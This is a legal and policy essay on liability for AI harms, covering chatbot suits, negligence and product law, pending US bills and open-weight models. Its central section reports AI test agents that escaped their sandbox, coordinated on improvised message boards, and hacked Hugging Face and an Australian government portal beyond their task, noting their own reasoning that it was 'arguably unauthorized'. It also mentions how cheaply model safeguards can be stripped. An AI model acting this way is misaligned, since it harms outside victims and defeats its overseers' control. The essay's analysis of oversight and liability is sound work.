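Psychotherapists sometimes have to break confidentiality to protect a patient's intended victim. California's supreme court ruled this in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman and later killed her. The therapist's relationship with the patient created an exception to the rule that people have no duty to prevent a stranger's crime.

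OpenAI argues that it has no comparable "special duty", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. A chatbot company does differ from a therapist. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to judge threats and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and may not know who they are.

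But OpenAI's system had already flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026), so the claimants are not saying that the company should have found one dangerous person among those millions by chance. The province alleges that staff recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If this is right, the false-alarm problem is much less of an excuse, because people had already examined this alarm. The model's refusals help OpenAI by showing that its safeguards often worked, but they also help the claimants by showing that the company's systems detected something wrong.

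OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold it used for contacting the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It makes sense to require that a threat be credible, but requiring that it also be imminent is harder to defend, because a person can prepare an attack for months and earlier notice gives the police more time to act.

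Requiring AI companies to report every alarm to the police would be bad policy. Nearly all the reports would be false, and few of the true ones would involve murder. A police visit can frighten a novelist and endanger someone in a mental health crisis. In a country that jails dissidents, a report about political violence could be far more dangerous than the conversation. People who expect to be reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so miss its advice to get help.

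A narrower duty could begin when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious threat to other people's lives. The law should protect a company that reports honestly and turns out to be mistaken. However, a duty that depends on what reviewers know gives companies a reason to employ fewer of them. The law would therefore have to require some basic monitoring, which would reduce every user's privacy.

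Even with such a duty, the families would have to prove causation, meaning that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited Van Rootselaar and found no grounds to act, so the court would have to consider evidence about what Canadian police do with similar reports.

### Strict liability and product liability

American courts apply strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but they point out that courts rarely extend the rule to new activities and usually stop applying it once a dangerous object has left the maker's control.

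A company that can pay for all the harm it causes has the same reason to take precautions under negligence as under strict liability. In the example of the $1 billion loss, it would buy the testing that saves $4 million and skip the testing that saves $1 million. Under strict liability, the company makes this calculation itself, and a jury does not have to guess the numbers afterwards. Strict liability also compensates the victim when a careful company causes harm.

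In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because it takes account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model brings society $100 million of benefits a year, earns its developer $10 million and does $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $20 million a year and withdraw the model, although society would be $70 million better off with it. Under negligence, the developer would not be liable for that harm and could keep selling the model, but the victims would bear the $30 million loss.

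The argument depends on the benefits being large. If the same model brought society only $20 million in benefits, it would do more harm than good, yet a developer that took every reasonable precaution could still sell it at a profit under a negligence rule. Courts are used to asking whether a defendant should have added a safeguard, but they are much less willing to decide that a product should not exist. Strict liability would make this model unprofitable without anyone having to make that judgment.

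Product liability lies between the two. A claimant usually has to show a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and the maker may be liable without proof that anyone was careless. In *Raine*, for example, the parents argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Choi thinks product liability differs less from negligence than it seems to, because American courts now often ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design.

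A chatbot may not count as a product. According to teaching slides from George Mason University (2026), if a court calls it a service or treats its answers as expression, the claimant loses access to a well-developed body of product law, which in some cases allows punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that product law can also miss harm that occurs without a sale. For example, if thieves steal an unreleased model's weights from a badly protected server, nobody has bought anything, but the developer may well have been negligent.

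He would fill two gaps in negligence law. First, courts should allow claims for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Second, they should adopt a malfunction rule, under which some behaviour is so plainly wrong that a jury may infer carelessness without further evidence. If a budgeting assistant empties a customer's bank account, for example, she could go to trial without first identifying the training mistake that caused it. This rule would help claimants a great deal, since the company holds nearly all the evidence.

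### The European directive and the AI LEAD Act

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. Compensation is available for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. The directive does not cover discriminatory hiring decisions or stolen pensions.

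The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and it can presume a defect if the company refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it. The company owes the victim no less when a third party contributed to the harm, such as a hacker who exploited a flaw. It keeps several defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that one.

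Suppose the girl in the pharmacy example lived in France and fell ill because the chatbot gave her father the wrong dose. Unlike in England, she would not have to prove that anyone was careless. But the company might reply that the harm came from information, which the directive's preamble excludes from its definition of a product, as with the content of an e-book. The comparison with a book is weak because a chatbot composes its answer for one person in response to a question, but the courts will have to decide.

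Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The pending bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide, which would end the argument in each state over whether a chatbot is a product. Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue developers over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings, and developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. Courts would still have to judge whether a safer design was reasonable, so claimants would need much of the same evidence as in a negligence case.

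### When the damages exceed what a company can pay

Liability deters a company only if it has enough to lose. Suppose the developer that could cause the $1 billion loss has assets of $300 million. The developer cannot pay more than that, whatever a court awards. The $2 million of testing would cut the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.6%.

| | Expected cost to the company if it skips the testing | Expected cost if it does the testing |
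|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1% × $300 million = $3 million | $2 million + 0.6% × $300 million = $3.8 million |
| Negligence | 1% × $300 million = $3 million | $2 million |

Under strict liability the company saves money by skipping the testing, even though the testing would save society $4 million. Under negligence it does the testing, because taking reasonable care frees it from all liability. This advantage of negligence depends on the court being able to tell whether the company took enough care. A company with less than $200 million would skip the testing under both rules.

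Governments can require AI companies to carry insurance, as they do for drivers. An insurer that could have to pay $1 billion will want to see the testing done, and it will charge a careless company more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an engineered pandemic. The damage could also exceed what any insurer or AI company could pay, so a government that relied on lawsuits would in effect be insuring the developer with public money. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that liability has to supplement safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

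### Does liability discourage useful products?

A company that pays for the harm its product does, but earns little from the benefits, may withdraw the product even if it is valuable. In the 1980s, for example, several American vaccine makers stopped production as lawsuits and insurance costs grew. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault.

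A chatbot company facing claims over suicides might block its chatbot from discussing mental health at all. That would protect the company from some lawsuits but hurt people who find it useful to talk when nobody else is awake. No family can sue over the loss of a conversation that might have helped. A court that applies Hand's formula properly should count this loss as part of the burden of the precaution, but a jury that has just heard from grieving parents may find that difficult.

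So far there is little sign that lawsuits are keeping AI products off the market. OpenAI had more than 20 cases against it by June 2026, according to Stan, but still began introducing a new system of autonomous agents in October. Cases that settle or remain pending may deter companies less than a large verdict would. Smaller companies, which cannot afford years of litigation, may already have dropped products without outsiders ever knowing.

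Ramakrishnan worries more that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. The Tumbler Ridge suits, for example, rest largely on what OpenAI's own monitoring found. A company that did no monitoring would have had no such records to hand over, although a court might call that careless too. He considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. He wants the law to let public bodies or neutral experts check that developers are investigating the risks properly, so that developers are no longer safer not knowing about them.

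## Who is responsible when an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. No one at OpenAI had told them to attack it. Here AI agents did the harm themselves, whereas the lawsuits over suicides and shootings concern what a person did after talking to a chatbot. The case is also a real example of the responsibility gap that Krook explored through a hypothetical pyramid scheme. It has a victim and a detailed record, and OpenAI admitted what had happened.

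### The breach of Hugging Face

The fullest record is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that make its public products refuse such work. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion.

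There had been warnings for weeks. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system, which became an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how significant it was. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's repairs happened to erase the message board, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

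Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' computers. On 9 July one of them took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. Over the following days agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, collected login details and copied some private data. Most already had the correct answer to their task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to require more. The break-in didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's grader required only the correct answer.

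Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced login details and informed law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The investigators used a downloadable model instead.

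OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, more than a week after the agents entered Hugging Face. Staff linked the alert to the breach the next day, and OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its role on 21 July. It later locked away the research model and paused some training, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face's announcement. If OpenAI had missed the link or kept quiet about it, Hugging Face might never have learned whom to hold responsible.

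### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access on 18 June, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

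Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The known harm was small, but an agency cannot fix the weakness or check what else the intruder reached until it knows about the break-in.

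### Why computer-crime law may not apply

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". A prosecutor who applied it to the Hugging Face breach would have to find someone with that intention:

1. The agents accessed the computers, but no court can convict an agent.
2. The employees who ran the test can commit crimes, but they meant the agents to attack practice software, not Hugging Face.
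3. A company generally commits a federal crime through employees who act and form the necessary intention in the course of their work. If no employee intended the access, the prosecutor has no intention to attribute to OpenAI.

The Act includes an offence of recklessly causing damage and another that requires no fault for the damage. Both require intentional access, so neither closes the gap for harm that nobody ordered.

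One passage in the agents' written reasoning about the attack on Hugging Face reads, "This is arguably unauthorized." In other runs, the agent described the activity as hacking in its reasoning and took no part in it. An employee who wrote such a sentence and carried on would have given a prosecutor strong evidence of knowledge. But a model's text does not show what anyone at OpenAI was thinking, and the company was not running its monitor for such reasoning on this test.

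Malicious use doesn't raise this difficulty. A thief who orders an agent to rob Hugging Face intends the access, and the agent is his tool. A prosecutor might liken OpenAI's staff to the thief by arguing that they strongly suspected what was coming and avoided finding out. The warnings in May and June support this argument, but they concerned OpenAI's own network and forbidden use of the internet. The staff may also have misjudged the warnings, which is different from deliberately ignoring the truth.

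Australia and Britain have the same gap. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised, and Britain's basic hacking offence is similar. The Medicare breach would therefore be hard to prosecute in Australia too, unless evidence emerged that someone at OpenAI meant it to happen.

A victim can sue under the American Act only over conduct that violates it, so the same gap exists in civil law. The Act also excludes claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but it would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Much of its loss was probably staff time and the cost of rebuilding systems, which a court might treat as purely financial and refuse to compensate. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, did not seem inclined to sue. "We strongly believe there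 was no malicious intent," he said of OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, the lack of malicious intent also makes the criminal case weak.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go rogue. Johnson (2026) finds no clear-cut answer in existing law in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. This gap matters more because the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe.

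### What exactly did OpenAI have to foresee?

A negligence claim generally succeeds only if the defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Lawyers can describe the same harm differently, and Abungu and colleagues (2026) observe that plaintiffs describe the risk broadly while defendants describe the exact event. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI should have foreseen that a model being tested for hacking might hack the wrong computer. OpenAI could reply that nobody expected agents on separate tasks to set up a message board, find flaws that the software's makers had missed, and search a particular company for answers they did not need.

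Both descriptions are accurate. Under the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the choice between them depends on whether the harm resulted from the risks that made the conduct careless. The main reason to isolate a hacking test is that the models might attack real computers. If OpenAI isolated its test carelessly, the attack on Hugging Face was the kind of harm that isolation was meant to prevent, however unusual the details. If a Hugging Face engineer had hurt his back lifting a replacement server, OpenAI could argue much more convincingly that his injury was not among the risks that made its conduct careless.

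The broad description seems fairer here, but a description can be too broad. "AI might cause harm" covers every accident involving AI, and a developer can't take precautions against a danger that vague. A useful description has to identify a precaution the developer could have taken. The broad description does that here, because OpenAI could have watched the agents more closely.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in this test. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That helps a plaintiff show both carelessness and causation. But OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so a court should ask what the version available in early July would have caught, which may have been less.

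OpenAI has a better excuse for the safeguards it reduced. Its models can be more than a hundred times less prone to compromise infrastructure in this test when they run with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. But a test with those safeguards might not reveal what a criminal could do after removing them. Monitoring does not have this drawback, because a monitor can alert staff without stopping the model from attempting the task.

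The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", will make a similar escape in 2027 easier to foresee. The Medicare breach came three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but other developers could not learn from it until September. Slow disclosure leaves the public exposed and may also help the next careless company argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Repairs to the law of liability

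Legislators can close the intent gap by changing the state of mind the law requires, or by barring companies from using the AI's autonomy as an excuse.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The pending bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a separate test for each group. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

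The test for operators combines two levels of fault, and the result depends on which one a court emphasises. If the operator must know that damage will follow, the test would cover few cases that the present law misses. If running an agent while aware of a serious and unjustified risk is enough, the warnings before the Hugging Face breach would matter a great deal. A dentist whose booking agent unexpectedly broke into a rival's calendar would probably not be held responsible under either reading.

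The test for developers is much stricter. Frontier developers test their models for hacking ability, so they would struggle to deny knowing about it, and most cases would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. Prosecutors could then bring criminal charges over ordinary carelessness, whereas the *Model Penal Code* reserves such charges for gross carelessness. Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. That threat would get their attention, but it would be harsh to imprison someone over a judgement about safeguards on which competent engineers disagreed. Congress could reserve prison for recklessness and use fines and compensation for ordinary carelessness.

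An advantage of the words "should have known" is that a developer could not escape liability just by never checking whether its agent could hack.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Hugging Face was such a third party. Because the clause covers unintended actions, a developer could not escape liability by pointing out that it never ordered the attack. If the clause imposed strict liability, the victim would not need to argue over what a monitor should have caught. Strict liability would also make the developer pay when a customer had ignored the developer's instructions, unless the law let the developer recover the money from the customer.

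Another pending proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

California has already made a more modest change. Since January 2026, its AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not defend itself against a claim in California by saying that the agents acted on their own. The victim would still have to prove her case, and OpenAI could still argue that the breach was unforeseeable or that it had taken reasonable care, because the law leaves those defences in place.

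| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it binds | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | In force | Whoever accesses the computer | Intentional access |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, operators | Pending | Those who run an agent | Knowledge that it will "recklessly" cause damage or loss |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, developers | Pending | Those who make an agent | Knew or should have known that it could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards |
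| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers | No intent to cause the harm |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Developers, modifiers and users | Unchanged, but the AI's autonomy is no defence |

All of these rules leave hard cases in which two parties made mistakes. Suppose a shop tells an agent to "get our competitor's prices by tonight" and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. The developer may have trained the agent badly, and the shop may have given it a careless instruction and failed to monitor it. A court would have to divide the loss between them, and jurors may not divide it evenly.

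Research on self-driving cars suggests how juries might assign blame. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian while one driver was in control and another could step in. When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. A jury that reasoned this way might put too much of the loss on the shop and too little on the developer. This would not change who paid in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI both made and ran the agents. Findings about car accidents are also a weak guide to hacking cases, because most people have driven a car but few have supervised an agent.

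### Preventing the next breach

Two bills pending in the House of Representatives are meant to prevent breaches or cut them short. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. It would create new security standards for companies, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). Forkast reports that the Department of Commerce and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the guidelines.

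Good guidelines would help even in a lawsuit. A judge deciding whether OpenAI isolated its test properly currently has little to compare it with except the practices of a few rival companies. A published standard might require every hacking test to have an independent monitor and a named person with the authority to stop it. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents still found flaws that nobody knew about. A standard would therefore need to assume that the sandbox may fail and require a second way to detect a failure.

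Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown, suspension or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also have to report incidents, and could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

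The bill's powers apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Carrier Management (2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The lack of intent that prevents prosecution under the hacking law would therefore give the government a reason to intervene. The definition could cover many minor errors, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, so officials would need to save emergency orders for serious danger.

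A kill switch would probably have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop its test and began doing so the day it discovered the activity, but by then the agents had been active on outside systems for more than a week without anyone at OpenAI knowing. The duty to report incidents might have helped more, especially for the Australian government, which wasn't told about its own portal for 84 days. A switch would be more useful against a developer that knew about the danger and refused to stop, or that had never worked out how to shut down thousands of copies of a model at once.

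### The cases and inquiries against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, and the case is pending. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled people about their safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It points to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office.

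The lawsuit avoids the intent gap because it concerns OpenAI's decisions about safeguards and its statements to the public, which people made deliberately. Winning it does not require proof that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. Public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, is still an uncertain basis for a case like this. A California appeal court upheld its use against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed what a judge would order it to fix.

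Bonta's office says OpenAI answered the subpoenas in the state's investigation with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents, where he called for new AI regulation. This puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Congress has not passed any of the bills that followed the breach.

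California also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted the company lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates of those incidents could matter more than the number. If many came before July, OpenAI will find it hard to call the Hugging Face breach unforeseeable. If most came afterwards, or were discovered only when the company searched its old records, they show a widespread problem but are weaker evidence of what its staff should have known when they restarted the test.

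## Can the rules reach models that anyone can download?

OpenAI could stop the test that led to the Hugging Face breach because the agents ran on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies that others have downloaded. Many guardrails assume that a company hosts the model, keeping the weights to itself and answering every request on its own machines.

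### What stops working after release

When someone runs a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer can't monitor what he does and has no account to close. Nobody can limit how many fake images he makes in a day. Verified access doesn't stop him either, because he already has the whole model and doesn't need to apply for a less restricted version. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a safer version, but it can't recall the old one, as Harris (2023) points out in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*.

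People can also remove the safeguards inside the model. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing them from one very capable model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Harris describes a student who took 15 minutes to install a version of Meta's Llama 2 that someone had already stripped of its safety features.

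A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, far too much for a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to use one must therefore rent computers or pay a company to run it for them. That company can monitor requests and close accounts, just as a developer can. A legislature could require anyone who runs a powerful model for others to watch for misuse, whether or not they trained it. This requirement wouldn't cover criminals who run models on their own hardware, and they can do more as small models keep getting better.

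### One app and the people behind it

Suppose a Californian company publishes an image model designed not to make nudes. A programmer abroad retrains it to undress people in photographs, posts the altered weights on a hosting site and sells an app that uses them. A man in Leeds buys the app and uses it on a picture of a colleague.

| Link in the chain | What it probably knows | Can a British court reach it? |
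|---|---|---|
| Original developer | That someone may alter the model, but not who | Yes, if it does business in Britain |
| Programmer | Exactly what the app is for | Only with another country's help |
| Hosting site | What the file's description and any complaints reveal | Often, if it is an established company |
| App store | What the app does, if it reviews apps before listing them | Yes |
| Payment firm | Who is selling, and what the seller says the product is | Yes |
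| User | That his colleague has not consented | Yes, once police identify him |

The programmer is the most to blame. Any reasonable person would see what his app is for, so he commits the English offence of supplying a tool for making such images. But he is also the hardest to catch, because he may never visit England.

The original developer has money and a known address, but it is much less clearly at fault. Its model was not made for fake nudes, and in a negligence claim it could argue that the programmer's work caused the harm. The claim would be stronger if the company had skipped a precaution that survives alteration, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models without text about biological threats. The models withstood much more hostile retraining than models with earlier safeguards,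 although they could still use dangerous information included in a request. The method would probably work less well against fake nudes, because nude photographs are far easier for a programmer to find than expert virology.

Hosting sites store too many files to test each one, but uploaders often advertise what a file does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but a complaint can make it liable if it then fails to act promptly. However, removal comes late. Harris reports that Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a model trained to produce hate speech, only after more than 1,500 downloads, and that the model remained available elsewhere.

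An app store that reviews an app called "Undress Anyone" can't claim it didn't know what the app does, and it can end sales to millions of phone owners at once. The programmer may then sell through a website, but he still needs a way to take payment, which gives card companies a lot of power. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after reports of abuse videos there, and within days the site had removed millions of videos from unverified uploaders. The decision also cost lawful performers income. A law that makes payment firms responsible for sellers should therefore cover only those the firms have good reason to suspect, and let wrongly excluded sellers appeal.

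### Who becomes the developer of an altered model?

Under the AI Act, a person who modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of the new version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier who can't find out the original figure instead uses a third of the threshold for that type of model. The thresholds are 10²³ calculations for a general-purpose model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

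The rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models to their own needs, but it also misses nearly everyone who removes safeguards. If the original training used $60 million of computing, the threshold is about $20 million, and removing the safeguards with $5,000 of computing uses one four-thousandth of that. The Act still covers the programmer in the example because he sells a finished system, and the ban on nudification systems applies however little computing he used. But someone who posts only the altered weights of a language model may have no duties as a provider.

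A draft American statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball takes the opposite approach. Under it, anyone who fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further for a particular purpose, "is a developer of that fine-tuned model". This would cover the programmer, but also a bakery that trains a model on its recipes, so it would work only if the duties depended on danger. A test of whether the change removed safeguards or added a dangerous ability would be better targeted than either rule, but officials can measure computing power much more easily than danger.

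### Should open-weight developers have the same duties?

Harris, who used to work at Meta, set out to design special rules for open-weight models and found that nearly all the rules made sense for hosted models too. He would require every developer to register models above a threshold, pass tests before release, and pay for harm from negligence or reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hosted developers would find it easier to comply, but he does not think that excuses open-weight developers.

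There is also an argument for stricter duties before release, because an open-weight developer that underestimates a danger cannot recall the model. It should at least test how the model behaves after attempts to remove its safeguards, because criminals will use that version. It could also offer a new model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights.

Harris's thresholds show how such duties can cover too many models. A model would count as higher risk if it either had more than 10 billion parameters or cost more than $100,000 to train. Many university models would qualify, including some that are far too weak to help a competent criminal.

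There are good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company. Researchers can examine and alter the model, which O'Brien and colleagues had to do to test their safeguards. Hugging Face's investigators also relied on a downloadable model. Free models keep a few companies from setting the price and terms for everyone.

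Companies on both sides have money at stake. In July 2026, after the Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter against limits. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter came out, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open-weight models. Anthropic had released no such models and competes with the companies that do.

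Some duties, but not all, can apply equally to developers who publish their models for download and those who host them on their own servers. Both can test a model, keep records and report what they find. Only developers who host their models can monitor every user or shut down every copy, so a law that required all developers to do so would in effect ban open publication. A legislature may decide that such a ban is right for the most dangerous models, but it should say so explicitly.

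The European Union treats open-weight developers more leniently. The AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. The new Product Liability Directive also exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the defects.

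The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists no ban on open publication among the draft's main provisions, although one complaint about the bill is that it would end open publication in the United States. The sponsors' announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention open weights. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which would leave room to publish safer ones.

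The bigger threat to open publication is the clause that makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Few companies would risk publishing a capable agent if the clause covered copies that strangers had altered, but they could continue if it covered only the versions they supplied. So although the complaint misdescribes the bill's purpose, it could turn out to be right about the effect. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence on altered copies.

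Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a rival bill that she has since revised, addressed part of this problem in its July text. It excluded harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". It also excluded information that people could already get in similar form, but only if they could get it from a source "other than a foundation model", a term for large general-purpose models. An American developer therefore could not excuse itself by showing that a Chinese model already gave the same answer. This stopped developers from using an earlier developer's carelessness as a defence, but it also meant that blocking a model might sometimes add very little safety.

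### Chinese models in American companies

The two House committees spent seven months investigating why American businesses use Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the committees' report it reviewed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American service providers' computers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so the US government had no payment to block.

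The committees' chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue, probably rightly, that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because a company can download it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. The comparison is weaker on cost, since they say that replacing a model can take months of work, but it doesn't require replacing physical equipment.

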